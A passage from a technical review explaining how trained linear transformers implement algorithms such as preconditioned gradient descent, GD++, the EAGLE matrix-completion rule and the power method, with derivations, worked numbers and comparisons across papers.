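Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, explained why training should arrive at these weights. They proved that the best possible single linear attention layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent. If the inputs are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, and $\Sigma$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$, the preconditioning matrix has the same eigenvectors as $\Sigma$ and the eigenvalues

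$$a_i=\frac{n}{(n+1)\lambda_i+\sum_k\lambda_k}$$

As the number of examples grows, $a_i$ approaches $1/\lambda_i$, so the step makes equal progress in all directions. With few examples, the sum in the denominator keeps the step small, because a small sample gives a poor estimate of the covariance. For ten examples in ten dimensions with $\Sigma=I$, every $a_i$ equals $10/21$, and the rule is plain gradient descent. According to Ahn and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues later proved that training a single layer by gradient descent reaches this optimum.

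This preconditioner is stored in the weights, so it reflects the training distribution and stays the same for every problem. Newton's method instead uses the curvature of the problem being solved, and Newton–Schulz iteration computes an approximate inverse from that problem.

### Deeper networks also transform the inputs

Stacking the hand-built layer gives one gradient step per layer, but trained networks with several layers did better than that. Von Oswald and colleagues found the reason in a looped network that applies one layer twice. The upper left block of $PW_V$, which is zero in the gradient-descent construction, had become a multiple of the identity:

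$$PW_V=\begin{pmatrix}-\gamma I&0\\0&-\eta/n\end{pmatrix}$$

Such a layer also changes each input $x_j$ to $(I-\gamma S)x_j$, where $S=\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, while the targets receive their gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues, who write $XX^\top$ for $S$ because they store inputs as columns, named this method GD++. By tuning only $\gamma$, the one extra parameter, they matched the looped network almost perfectly. Interpolating between trained and constructed weights again left the loss unchanged.

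The transformation helps because it evens out the eigenvalues of $S$. After one layer, $S$ becomes $(I-\gamma S)S(I-\gamma S)$, so each eigenvalue changes according to

$$\lambda\;\rightarrow\;\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$$

For problems with 25 examples, training gave $\gamma=0.099$. The eigenvalues of $S$ over 10,000 such problems lay between 0.097 and 7.7. The formula maps 0.097 to 0.095 and 7.7 to 0.43, and it maps no eigenvalue in this range above 1.5. One layer therefore reduces the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest from about 80 to at most 16, so the next gradient step can make progress in directions whose eigenvalues were previously too small relative to the largest.

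A larger $\gamma$ would flatten the eigenvalues more, but it could also set one to zero. This happens to any eigenvalue equal to $1/\gamma$, and later layers then have no information about that direction. With the trained $\gamma$, $1/\gamma$ is 10.1, safely above the largest eigenvalue. In the experiments, condition numbers rose sharply once $\gamma$ exceeded 0.1.

In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) proved that GD++, with suitable coefficients in each layer, is a second-order method that converges at the same rate as Newton–Schulz iteration. They offer this as a plausible explanation for the fast convergence that Fu and colleagues observed. However, they proved only that such coefficients exist, and only for linear attention, whereas the network Fu and colleagues studied used softmax.

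Whether training finds the GD++ form in deeper networks depends partly on the loss function. For networks of any depth, Ahn and colleagues found a family of weights in which the gradient of the loss comes arbitrarily close to zero. In this family, each layer takes a gradient step preconditioned by a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$ and also transforms the inputs. If $\Sigma=I$, the result is exactly GD++. They did not show that these weights are optimal, and they proved that the loss can have several critical points.

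Their experiments support the theory. They trained three-layer networks on five-dimensional inputs whose covariance had eigenvalues 1, 1, 1, 1/4 and 1/16. In every layer, the block that preconditions the gradient approached a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$, and the block that transforms the inputs approached a multiple of the identity. The gradient steps grew from layer to layer, which makes sense because the inputs became better conditioned. They had fixed the remaining blocks at zero before training, so the experiment doesn't test whether training would produce this block structure by itself.

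### Extracting EAGLE

The matrix-completion network of Lutz and colleagues is the most complete example of extraction. It must fill in the block $D$ of a low-rank matrix from the visible blocks $A$, $B$ and $C$. If $D is a single number, the task is ordinary regression, with the example inputs in the rows of $A$, their targets in $C$ and the query in $B$. If $D$ is larger, the task is Nyström extrapolation, which approximates a large matrix from some of its rows and columns. The training matrices had rank 10 and condition numbers around 1,000.

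Lutz and colleagues trained the same type of linear transformer under three sets of constraints, which stand for different kinds of hardware:

- In the unconstrained regime, every layer could use full-size weight matrices.
- In the computation-limited regime, the query and key matrices had rank 5, about a quarter of the width of $A$. This makes each layer cheaper.
- In the distributed regime, the columns of $A$ and $B$ were split among several machines. Each attention head could compare only the data on its own machine, but could send results to the others.

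They then simplified the trained weights step by step, checking after each change that the network still worked. Reducing eight heads per layer to one had little effect on the test error, except in the distributed regime, which needs one head per machine. Next they set entries to zero if their magnitude was below 1.5 times the average in their matrix, and replaced each remaining entry with one of a few shared values. They also tested whether the resulting matrices were sparse, random or of low rank, and looked for a pattern in how their scale changed from layer to layer.

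In the unconstrained regime, the two weight products of every layer reduced to

$$W_QW_K^\top\approx\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_1I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_VW_P^\top\approx\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_2I&0\\0&\alpha_3I\end{pmatrix}$$

Only the three numbers $\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\alpha_3$ differed between layers. The same pattern appeared in ten training runs with different random seeds.

The update rule follows by multiplying out the attention formula. Tokens are now the rows of $Z$, with $A$ and $C$ side by side in the upper rows and $B$ and $D$ in the lower ones. A mask lets them attend only to the upper rows, which are complete. Because $W_QW_K^\top$ ignores the last columns, the scores are $\alpha_1AA^\top$ for the upper rows and $\alpha_1BA^\top$ for the lower ones. The values are $\alpha_2A$ and $\alpha_3C$. Multiplying scores by values gives the correction that the layer adds to $Z$:

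$$\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_1\alpha_2\,AA^\top A&\alpha_1\alpha_3\,AA^\top C\\ \alpha_1\alpha_2\,BA^\top A&\alpha_1\alpha_3\,BA^\top C\end{pmatrix}$$

Both products of coefficients are negative in the trained network. Writing them as $-\eta\rho$ and $-\gamma\rho$, where $\rho$ sets the overall scale, turns the layer into two lines:

$$\begin{pmatrix}A\\B\end{pmatrix}\leftarrow\begin{pmatrix}A\\B\end{pmatrix}(I-\eta\rho A^\top A),\qquad \begin{pmatrix}C\\D\end{pmatrix}\leftarrow\begin{pmatrix}C\\D\end{pmatrix}-\gamma\rho\begin{pmatrix}A\\B\end{pmatrix}A^\top C$$

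Lutz and colleagues call this rule EAGLE, short for Emergent Algorithm for Global Low-rank Estimation. Here $\eta$ belongs to the data and $\gamma$ to the query, the reverse of the notation for GD++. As in the gradient-descent construction, the slot for $D$ fills with the negative of the answer, so the sign has to be flipped at the end. (The printed algorithm leaves out this flip, while the convergence proof uses a plus sign in the update of $D$.)

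The other two regimes led to variants of the same rule. In the distributed network, each machine applied the data update to its own columns and sent the others only its changes to $C$ and $D$, which the program averages. With the dimensions used in training, each machine sent 40 numbers per layer. The architecture did not require such short messages, since the heads could have shared all their data.

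In the computation-limited network, the upper left block was a matrix of rank 5 instead of the identity. Its eigenvalues and entries resembled those of $GG^\top$, where $G$ is a random matrix with five orthonormal columns. Each layer therefore appears to compress $A$ to the much narrower matrix $AG$, apply the update there and expand the result. This random compression is called sketching. The fit is looser than in the unconstrained regime. The blocks of the two weight products should contain the same sketch, but they still differed by 28% after rescaling.

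### How closely EAGLE reproduces the network

To measure faithfulness, Lutz and colleagues ran the extracted program next to the trained network and compared the whole matrix $Z$ after every layer. The table gives the mean squared difference per entry, multiplied by 10,000 and averaged over ten seeds.

| Regime | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2.36 | 5.27 | 3.70 | 2.16 |
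| Distributed | 0.62 | 1.40 | 1.28 | 1.32 |
| Computation-limited | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The largest value, $5.27 \times 10^{-4}$, corresponds to a typical difference of 0.023 per entry. Under the sampling scheme, entries of the input matrices are typically about 0.31 in size, so at worst the program and the network differ by roughly 7% of the size of a typical input entry. The table does not adjust for the size of the state at each layer. As the data update shrinks $A$ and $B$, the same absolute difference becomes a larger relative one, so the falling values after layer 2 do not necessarily mean that the match improves.

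The very small differences in the computation-limited regime depend on using each layer's own sketch, which comes from its learned weights. A program with freshly drawn random sketches would produce different states. The small differences therefore support the form of the update, but they do not test whether any random sketch would work equally well.

The rule can be simplified further by fixing the ratio $\gamma/\eta$ at 1.92, although it varied a little between layers. This changed the predictions by a mean squared difference of $3.5\times10^{-4}$. The trained network's error was about $10^{-3}$, so the simplified rule is closer to the network than the network is to the correct answer.

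### Singular values and step sizes

The data update acts on each singular value $\sigma$ of $A$ separately:

$$\sigma\;\rightarrow\;\sigma(1-\eta\rho\sigma^2)$$

Large singular values shrink more than small ones, so the gaps between them narrow. A singular value becomes zero when $\eta\rho\sigma^2=1$, so the constants need care. Lutz and colleagues report $\eta\approx1$ and $\gamma\approx1.9$ for the trained network, and their algorithm sets $\rho=1/\lVert A\rVert^2$, where $\lVert A\rVert$ is the largest singular value of the current matrix. Taken literally, these values would reduce the largest singular value to zero in the first layer. The query update would overshoot in that singular value's direction, leaving an error of $-0.9$ times the original that no later layer could correct.

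The trained network avoids this in its first layer because its weights are fixed, so the scale $\rho$ is a constant for each layer and cannot depend on the current matrix. Training set $\rho$ to about $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the largest singular value in a typical batch of 1,024 matrices. Most matrices have a largest singular value below $r$. If a matrix has singular values $0.6r$ and $0.06r$, the first layer reduces them to $0.384r$ and $0.0598r$, and their ratio falls from 10 to 6.4.

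This protection is incomplete. With $\eta$ exactly 1, the first layer reduces every singular value up to $r$ to at most $0.385r$. The value $0.384r$ would then be among the largest in its batch, and a second layer scaled in the same way would almost erase it. By then the query updates would have reduced the error in that direction to a little under 30% of its original size. These constants therefore suit a network with a few layers better than an iteration run to convergence. Another problem is that when a matrix has a norm above $\sqrt2\,r$, its largest singular value grows instead of shrinking. This is consistent with the occasional spikes in the training loss, which Lutz and colleagues attribute to unusually large matrices.

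The algorithm itself uses $\eta=1/3$ and $\gamma=1$, with $\rho$ computed from the current matrix. Each step then shrinks the largest singular value to two thirds of its size, so it never vanishes. One third is also the largest $\eta$ for which singular values always keep their order. For example, singular values of 1 and 0.1 become 0.667 and 0.0997 after one step. The next table continues this example, with $A$ rescaled after every step so that its largest singular value is 1. The last column gives the fraction of the original error that remains in the weaker direction.

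| Step | Smaller singular value before the step | Error left after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.990 |
| 3 | 0.223 | 0.920 |
| 5 | 0.475 | 0.636 |
| 7 | 0.845 | 0.103 |
| 8 | 0.966 | 0.0069 |
| 9 | 0.998 | 0.00002 |

The first step removes the whole error in the stronger direction. Gradient descent with the same step size but without the data update would remove 1% of the weaker direction's error at each step and need about 1,060 steps to get as far as EAGLE does in nine.

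Like Newton–Schulz iteration, the example converges slowly at first and then quickly. While the smaller singular value is far below 1, it grows by a factor of nearly 1.5 per step. Once it is close to 1, a gap of $\delta$ shrinks to about $1.5\,\delta^2$. Lutz and colleagues prove second-order convergence for the algorithm with its own constants, not for the trained network.

### Gradient descent or Newton

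With $\eta=1/3$, rescaling $A$ to norm 1 after each layer turns the data update into

$$A\;\leftarrow\;\tfrac12\,(3I-AA^\top)A$$

This is a Newton–Schulz iteration that drives all non-zero singular values of $A$ to 1, unlike the rule for $M_k$, which approximates an inverse. The computation still has the effect of an inverse, although no token or block ever holds one. Every data update multiplies both $AA^\top$ and $BA^\top$ on the right by the same matrix. If $AA^\top$ is invertible, the accumulated factor that turns it into a multiple of the identity must be a multiple of $(AA^\top)^{-1}$. The product $BA^\top C$ has then become a multiple of the correct value of $D$, $BA^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}C$, so a single query update with the right step size can recover $D$.

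The query update looks like gradient descent. Lutz and colleagues also derived a version of EAGLE that keeps explicit coefficients $W$ for expressing the rows of $B$ through the rows of $A$:

$$W\;\leftarrow\;W-\gamma\rho\,(WA-B)A^\top$$

This is a gradient step on the squared error $\lVert WA-B\rVert^2$, computed with the current, transformed $A$ and $B$. After every layer, multiplying $W$ by the original $C$ gives exactly EAGLE's estimate of $D$.

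Researchers agree on the formula for the combination but disagree about what to call it. Von Oswald et al., Ahn et al. and Vladymyrov et al. describe it as preconditioned gradient descent. Lutz et al. object that the network never receives or stores a parameter $W$ to optimise, and that it improves the conditioning in every layer instead of completing this before the descent begins. They regard the method as a Newton–Schulz loop wrapped around direct prediction. Yet they acknowledge that GD++ is the same update when $D$ is a single number, and their own version with $W$ shows that the gradient-descent interpretation is algebraically exact.

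Plain gradient descent would set $\alpha_2$ to zero and pass $A$ through the network unchanged. The trained networks have a clearly non-zero $\alpha_2$ in every regime, which rules out plain gradient descent without any argument about convergence rates. Fu and colleagues found far more progress per layer than simple gradient steps allow, which is consistent with this kind of update, but nobody has extracted it from their softmax network.

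### Noise can change the rule

Lutz and colleagues also trained their network on matrices with Gaussian noise of variance 0.01, about a tenth of the variance of the entries. The weights kept the same structure, and the singular values and errors changed similarly from layer to layer. This shows that EAGLE does not depend on noiseless data, but the noise was mild and had a known, fixed level.

Vladymyrov and colleagues made noise a central part of the problem. They drew a new noise level $\sigma$ for every sequence, so the network had to judge from the examples how far to trust them. Linear transformers whose weight products are diagonal provide a convenient way to study this, because four numbers per layer describe them completely. With $g=\sum_iy_ix_i$ and $q=\sum_iy_i^2$, such a layer performs

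$$x_j\leftarrow x_j+\omega_{xx}Sx_j+\omega_{xy}\,y_j\,g,\qquad y_j\leftarrow y_j+\omega_{yx}\,g^\top x_j+\omega_{yy}\,q\,y_j$$

GD++ uses only $\omega_{xx}$ and $\omega_{yx}$. The other two coefficients let the layer respond to noise. A negative $\omega_{yy}$ shrinks the targets more when they are large, as they tend to be in noisy sequences. Similarly, with 20 examples, the best linear estimator multiplies the least-squares solution by about 0.95 if $\sigma=1$ and by about 0.44 if $\sigma=5$. The coefficient $\omega_{xy}$ mixes information about the noise into the inputs, so that the next layer takes a smaller gradient step when the examples fit a linear rule poorly.

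The team trained networks with one to seven layers on ten-dimensional problems with 20 examples. Networks restricted to GD++ performed about as well as ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) that assumed one noise level for all sequences. Networks with all four coefficients and at least five layers matched or beat a version of ridge regression that estimated each sequence's noise and had two additional tuned parameters. GD++ therefore describes the trained networks well when the noise level is fixed, but poorly when it varies.

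These experiments also show a danger in simplifying weights. When $\sigma$ could be either 1 or 3, the trained matrices were mostly diagonal, possibly with a small low-rank part. Networks restricted to diagonal weights from the start had a higher loss at these two noise levels but did better at levels absent from training. Vladymyrov and colleagues believe that the two kinds of network differ even in the experiments where their losses were almost the same. A small change in loss after deleting off-diagonal entries is therefore weak evidence that these entries do nothing.

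### Where weight reading breaks down

Even with linear attention, depth makes weights harder to compare. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a network with five separate layers and matched its predictions almost perfectly with GD++, using a different $\eta$ and $\gamma$ for each layer. However, averaging the trained and constructed weights usually increased the loss, though it worked for some random seeds. Scalings in one layer can compensate for scalings in another, which the simple single-layer correction does not account for. The formula may still be right in such a case, but comparing the weights no longer confirms it directly.

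For small scores, $e^z\approx1+z$, so softmax attention behaves roughly like linear attention with a constant added to every score. In the experiments, a single softmax head could not match one gradient step. Two heads came much closer, because the constants cancel if one head subtracts what the other adds. The trained weights showed this cancellation. Each head's matrix $W_K^\top W_Q$ had sizeable off-diagonal entries, but after scaling by the heads' output weights, these entries had opposite signs and almost vanished in the sum. The gradient step was therefore visible only when the heads were examined together. Layer normalisation also reduced both accuracy and agreement with gradient descent.

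Ahn and colleagues proved that the gradient-descent weights remain optimal, with a different step size, when a single attention layer uses ReLU scores and the inputs have $\Sigma=I$, provided that the last row of $W_K^\top W_Q$ is zero. They did not prove this for several layers or for softmax.

All the formulas above also assume that each token contains both an input and its target. When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and targets in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched only one gradient step. Its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token during training, apparently because it copied each target next to its input. Counting layers therefore overestimates the number of solver steps in this format. The team could train this network only with softmax in the first layer, which makes the copying step harder to write as a simple matrix formula.

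Feedforward layers, the small networks that transform each token separately, limit the method most. A feedforward layer placed before attention replaces $x_i$ with learned features $m(x_i)$, and the attention layer can then perform gradient descent on a linear model of these features. Von Oswald and colleagues found that networks of this kind fitted sine waves much as gradient descent on learned features does. The update rule remains simple, but $m$ is itself a trained network, so the extracted algorithm still contains learned weight matrices. For a 12-layer network with feedforward layers and four linear attention heads per layer, they compared only its behavior with that of GD++. The two behaved very similarly, and the team hypothesized that the network approximates GD++.

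## Eigenvector computation and the power method

For least squares, researchers trained a network and then looked for the update rule in its weights. One eigenvector problem also has a theorem that predicts the weights. The theorem shows how training can lead to a textbook algorithm and how much that outcome depends on the starting weights.

An eigenvector of a matrix $S$ is a direction $v$ that the matrix stretches without turning, so $Sv=\lambda v$. The stretching factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue, and the leading eigenvector has the largest eigenvalue. If the columns of $X$ are data points $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the matrix $S=XX^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues, and its leading eigenvector is the direction along which the points are most spread out from the origin. For centred data, this direction is the first principal component.

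The power method finds it by repeated multiplication. It starts from a random vector $a_0$, multiplies by $S$, rescales the result to length one and repeats:

$$a_{k+1}=\frac{Sa_k}{\lVert Sa_k\rVert}$$

To see why this works, write the start vector as a combination of eigenvectors, $a_0=b_1v_1+\dots+b_dv_d$. Each multiplication by $S$ multiplies the coefficient of $v_i$ by $\lambda_i$, while the rescaling leaves the proportions alone. After $k$ steps, the size of the second component relative to the first is

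$$\frac{b_2}{b_1}\left(\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}\right)^k$$

With eigenvalues 1 and 0.5 and equal coefficients, the vector starts 45 degrees away from $v_1$ and is 3.6 degrees away after four steps. If the second eigenvalue is 0.99, the same accuracy takes 276 steps.

### A hand-built power method and trained networks

In *Learning Spectral Methods by Transformers*, He, Cao and colleagues (2025) constructed a transformer that approximates the power method. Each iteration takes two layers, one to multiply the current vector $a$ by $S$ and one to rescale the result. Their architecture has no built-in normalisation, so the second layer approximates division by $\lVert Sa\rVert$ with a weighted sum of ReLU functions, one for each attention head. For an approximation error $\varepsilon$, their bound on the number of heads is proportional to $\lambda_1^d/\varepsilon^2$, which grows exponentially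 with the dimension $d$ if $\lambda_1>1$.

To find further eigenvectors, the network subtracts $\hat\lambda vv^\top$ from $S$, where $\hat\lambda$ is the estimated eigenvalue, and starts again. The theorem gives $2\tau+4k+1$ layers for $k$ eigenvectors. Each iteration takes two layers, so this allows $\tau$ iterations in total, although the algorithm as written runs $\tau$ iterations for each eigenvector. The input also has to contain an identity matrix, empty slots for intermediate results and the random start vectors.

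He and colleagues then trained networks based on GPT-2 to predict eigenvectors and found that the networks did not need these additions to the input. The table gives the average cosine similarity between predicted and true eigenvectors for a network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer.

| Eigenvector | Trained network | Power method |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Second | 0.86 | 0.43 |
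| Third | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Fourth | 0.45 | 0.21 |

The trained network has too few layers to run the construction. For four eigenvectors, the formula requires 17 layers before the first iteration. He and colleagues replaced $4k$ with $4(k-1)$ to choose a fair number of iterations for the power method, but even this version requires 13 layers. The network is also far more accurate than the baseline, so it probably uses a faster method or exploits regularities in the training matrices.

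In other comparisons, He and colleagues varied the network's depth and found a linear relationship between the number of layers and the number of power iterations, which they regard as confirming their theory. However, they compared only the accuracy of the two methods, whereas Fu and colleagues compared individual errors. The training loss is a further complication because, as printed, it penalizes the opposite sign to the one in the training label, even though $-v$ is an eigenvector whenever $v$ is. Part of what the network learns may therefore be the sign convention of the software that produced the labels.

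### Training that converges to the power method

*Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*, by Lyumin Wu, Chenyang Zhang and Yuan Cao, analyses a simpler network whose training can be followed exactly. Its input contains the data and a random unit vector $a$:

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}X&0\\0&a\end{pmatrix}$$

As in the construction of He and colleagues, the network receives a start vector as part of its input. A layer of linear attention with a residual connection and normalisation then performs

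$$E\;\leftarrow\;\mathrm{LN}\left(E+VEE^\top WE\right)$$

where $V$ and $W$ are learned matrices and LN divides each column by its length. The network applies the same layer $L$ times and returns the lower half of the last column. The loss is the squared distance between this vector and the leading eigenspace, averaged over random problems. (The eigenspace is a line unless several eigenvectors share the largest eigenvalue.) Nothing in the loss refers to the power method or its intermediate vectors.

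Training starts with $W=0$ and with $V$ zero except for an identity matrix in its lower left block. Wu and colleagues prove that, after any number $t$ of training steps, the weights still have the form

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&w_tI\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\v_tI&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Only the two numbers $w_t$ and $v_t$ change. In the last column, $W$ copies $a$ into the upper half, where multiplication by $EE^\top$ turns it into a multiple of $Sa$. $V$ then moves the result back to the lower half, and the residual connection adds it to $a$. With $c=w_tv_t$, one layer performs

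$$a\;\leftarrow\;\frac{a+c\,Sa}{\lVert a+c\,Sa\rVert}$$

and leaves the data columns unchanged. As training continues, $c$ grows without limit, so $c\,Sa$ comes to dominate $a$. The output of $L$ layers therefore approaches $S^La/\lVert S^La\rVert$, which is exactly the result of $L$ steps of the power method. The loss approaches a positive value, because $L$ steps of the power method do not quite reach the eigenvector either.

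The proof relies on three assumptions about the data. First, the columns of $X$ have length one, so normalisation does not alter them and every layer multiplies by the same $S$. Second, the distribution of $X$ stays the same under every rotation, so the gradient matrices must be multiples of the identity. This is a strong restriction, because it excludes the effect seen in the regression networks of Ahn and colleagues, where an uneven distribution of inputs gave the weights a preferred set of directions. Third, the average of $1/\lambda_d$, where $\lambda_d$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $S$, must be finite. Wu and colleagues use this to calculate how fast the weights grow.

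Once the symmetry has reduced training to a single number $c$, the rest of the argument is fairly intuitive. Each layer multiplies the component along $v_j$, relative to the leading one, by

$$\frac{1+c\lambda_j}{1+c\lambda_1}$$

As $c$ grows, this fraction falls toward $\lambda_j/\lambda_1$, so a larger $c$ always reduces the loss. But in the long run $c$ grows only like $\sqrt t$, so doubling it takes four times as many training steps. The proof also assumes at least three dimensions, a sufficiently small learning rate and gradients averaged over all possible problems instead of a finite sample.

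The experiments used a sample of 10,000 matrices. In one task the columns were random unit vectors, and in the other they were randomly rotated copies of a fixed set of vectors. With 32 data points in 16 dimensions and ten passes through the layer, the trained matrices had the predicted form, with only small entries elsewhere. The two numbers grew roughly as $t^{1/4}$, consistent with the theorem.

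### What normalisation contributes

Wu and colleagues also trained single layers to output the correct result of one step of the power method. With normalisation, the layer's loss can come arbitrarily close to zero. They tested this layer in 8 and 16 dimensions with 16, 32 and 64 data points. The loss fell steadily in every configuration, and the training and test curves were almost identical.

Without normalisation, the loss levelled off above zero. The residual connection always contributes a copy of $a$, and a normalised layer can make this copy negligible by increasing $c$, because the division removes the extra length. An unnormalised layer would produce a vector that is much too long, so training settles on a compromise. If the target is $Sa$ itself, Wu and colleagues show that $c$ converges to

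$$c^*=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[a^\top Sa]}{\mathbb{E}\lVert Sa\rVert^2}$$

For 32 random unit vectors in 16 dimensions, the two averages are 2 and 5.875, so $c^*\approx0.66$. If the target is $Sa$ rescaled to length one, the corresponding formula gives at most 0.072.

These values slow the method down when the layer runs repeatedly. If the two largest eigenvalues are 5 and 4, the power method takes 11 steps to reduce the second component tenfold relative to the first. A layer with $c=0.66$ takes 14 steps, and one with $c=0.072$ takes 43. Wu and colleagues tracked angular errors over 25 repetitions in their experiments and found the same ordering between normalised and unnormalised layers.

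### How much the starting weights decide

Wu and colleagues describe their theorem as an "algorithmic implicit bias": many mechanisms could predict the leading eigenvector, and gradient descent selects the power method. A short calculation with their layer suggests that the starting weights are responsible for much of this selection. Suppose the lower right blocks of $V$ and $W$, which are zero throughout training, contained $v'I$ and $w'I$ instead. Since $a$ has length one, $aa^\top a=a$, and the last column before normalisation would be

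$$(1+v'w')\,a+vw\,Sa$$

Setting $v'w'=-1$ and $vw=1$ cancels the residual copy and leaves $Sa$. A layer without normalisation can therefore represent an unrescaled power step exactly, although training from these starting weights never reaches this solution.

With the same two blocks, the normalised network can converge faster than the power method. If $v'w'$ is slightly below $-1$, each layer multiplies $a$ by a positive multiple of $S-\mu I$ for some small $\mu>0$. The second component then shrinks by a factor of $(\lambda_2-\mu)/(\lambda_1-\mu)$ per layer, which is less than $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$. With eigenvalues 1 and 0.5 and $\mu=0.25$, the factor is one third instead of one half. If the smallest eigenvalue is bounded away from zero, a small enough $\mu$ speeds up the decay of every unwanted component, so the power method is not the lowest-loss solution this architecture can represent.

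Training does not reach these weights because $v'$ has no effect while $w'$ is zero, and vice versa, so both gradients start at exactly zero and stay there. Small random values in both blocks might grow and lead to a different solution, but the theorem does not cover that case, and the experiments used the same starting weights as the theorem.

Fan, Rosu and colleagues (2025) treat starting weights differently in *In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning*. Their network classifies many points from a few labels. In the hand-built version, the first stage constructs a graph Laplacian from the distances between points, then uses linear attention to find the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues by a procedure similar to the power method. The second stage performs gradient descent on the labels. Fan and colleagues then train both stages together and say that the trained network can depart from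 the hand-built algorithm where this helps.

### One layer, two names

After finite training, $c$ is finite, so a trained layer computes $a+c\,Sa$ and rescales it. Because $a+c\,Sa=(I+cS)a$, the layer performs one step of the power method on $I+cS$. This matrix has the same eigenvectors as $S$ but eigenvalues $1+c\lambda_i$, so the method converges to the same vector as it would on $S$, but more slowly.

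The formula also has a second reading, which is a derivation from the paper's weights and not part of its theorem. Consider the function

$$f(a)=a^\top Sa$$

Among vectors of length one, the leading eigenvector gives it its largest value. The gradient of $f$ is $2Sa$, so a gradient ascent step of size $c/2$ takes $a$ to

$$a+\frac c2\cdot2Sa=a+c\,Sa$$

Dividing by the length returns the vector to the unit sphere. Optimisation textbooks call this procedure projected gradient ascent. It is identical to the power method on $I+cS$ for every matrix, start vector and number of layers, so researchers cannot use outputs, weights or interventions to choose between the two names.

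Multiplying $S$ by a constant makes a difference to this layer but not to the power method on $S$, so the name "power method" may mislead readers. "Gradient ascent" draws attention to the step size and makes the dependence on scale easier to see. It is safest to state the formula together with the value of $c$.

### Telling the rivals apart

Other candidates are different algorithms, and suitably chosen matrices can distinguish them. Suppose that the largest eigenvalue of $S$ is 1, the second is 0.5 and the others lie between 0 and 0.5. After four layers, the power method has reduced the second component to $0.5^4=0.0625$ of its original relative size, while a network with $c=1$ has reduced it only to $(1.5/2)^4=0.316$.

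Repeated squaring is much faster than the power method. It computes $S^2$, $S^4$, $S^8$ and $S^{16}$ in four layers and multiplies the start vector by $S^{16}$, which leaves $0.5^{16}\approx0.000015$. Sixteen steps of the power method give the same result, so the two algorithms produce the same vectors at different speeds, much like Newton–Schulz iteration and gradient descent.

The Lanczos method uses the same products with $S$ as the power method but keeps the earlier ones. From $a$, $Sa$, $S^2a$, $S^3a$ and $S^4a$, it forms the unit-length combination with the largest value of $a^\top Sa$. Its accuracy depends on the whole spectrum. If $S$ has only two distinct eigenvalues, a single multiplication gives an exact answer. For eigenvalues spread between 0 and 0.5, a standard Chebyshev polynomial argument shows that some combination of the five vectors reduces every unwanted component to at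 most $1/577$, or about 0.0017.

The next table gives these factors for $S$ and two modified matrices. The third row is the faster variant that the architecture of Wu and colleagues can represent but that their training does not reach. The Lanczos figures are those guaranteed by the Chebyshev bound.

| Candidate, four layers | $S$ | $4S$ | $S+I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power method on $S$ | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.316 |
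| Power method on $I+S$ ($c=1$) | 0.316 | 0.130 | 0.482 |
| Power method on $S-0.25I$ | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.260 |
| Repeated squaring | 0.000015 | 0.000015 | 0.010 |
| Lanczos | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |

Multiplying $S$ by 4 changes only the two methods that add or subtract a fixed multiple of the identity. Adding the identity to $S$ slows every candidate except Lanczos, whose set of possible combinations stays the same. Both changes are possible without breaking the rule that the columns of $X$ have length one. Repeating every column four times gives $4S$, and appending $d$ perpendicular unit vectors gives $S+I$. (With unit-length columns the eigenvalues add up to $n$, so they would be larger than in this example, and a test of this kind would have to scale $c$, $\mu$ and the added multiple of the identity accordingly.)

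Changing the number of distinct eigenvalues also helps identify Lanczos. If the two largest eigenvalues stay the same and all the others are set to 0.5, the power method still needs as many steps to suppress the second component, while Lanczos needs only one multiplication.

A test on a single spectrum can make a layer look like a slow version of the power method on $S$. In the four-layer network with $c=1$, the remaining error of 0.316 is equivalent to about 1.7 steps of that method. The equivalent is 1.0 steps when the second eigenvalue is 0.1 and 1.9 steps when it is 0.9, so no fixed number of power steps per layer fits all three cases.

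The rate at which the error falls across layers gives further evidence. On a logarithmic scale, the power method's error falls along a straight line, while the error of repeated squaring curves downwards because the exponent doubles at every layer. Wu and colleagues applied their trained layers between 1 and 25 times and found nearly straight lines, which rules out repeated squaring. They also saved the one-layer model after 100, 300 and 2,000 training steps. The lines became steeper with training and approached the power method's line, as expected if $c$ grows.

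### Eigenvectors of the weights

Li and Altafini (2026), in *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method*, connect the power method with ordinary language models. They multiply a layer's output and value weights to obtain a matrix $F$, and ask whether tokens turn towards the leading eigenvector of $F$ as they pass through the layer. Since $F$ consists of weights, this eigenvector is the same for every prompt, so a network that behaves this way is not solving an eigenvector problem contained in its input.

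The analogy is closest in ALBERT, a language model with the same weights in every layer. Once all tokens have become equal, a layer adds $Fx$ to each token $x$ and rescales, which is the update of Wu and colleagues with $F$ in place of $cS$. In the base version of ALBERT, the two largest eigenvalues of $F$ are 3.86 and 3.77, so each layer shrinks the second component by only about 2% relative to the first, and about 80% remains after the model's 12 layers. Li and Altafini found that the tokens often ended up in the plane of the first two eigenvectors. When they extended the model to 60 identical layers, the tokens usually aligned with the first eigenvector. In two larger versions, the leading eigenvalue is complex, so the tokens keep rotating within a plane instead of converging.

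GPT-2, BERT and GPTNeo have different weights in each layer, so the target direction, the leading eigenvector, changes from layer to layer. Tokens moved towards the current layer's eigenvector more often than away from it in almost every layer, but their correlation with it remained low. These tests used random vectors as input, left out the feedforward networks and simplified the normalisation. Restoring the omitted parts weakened the alignment in all the models.

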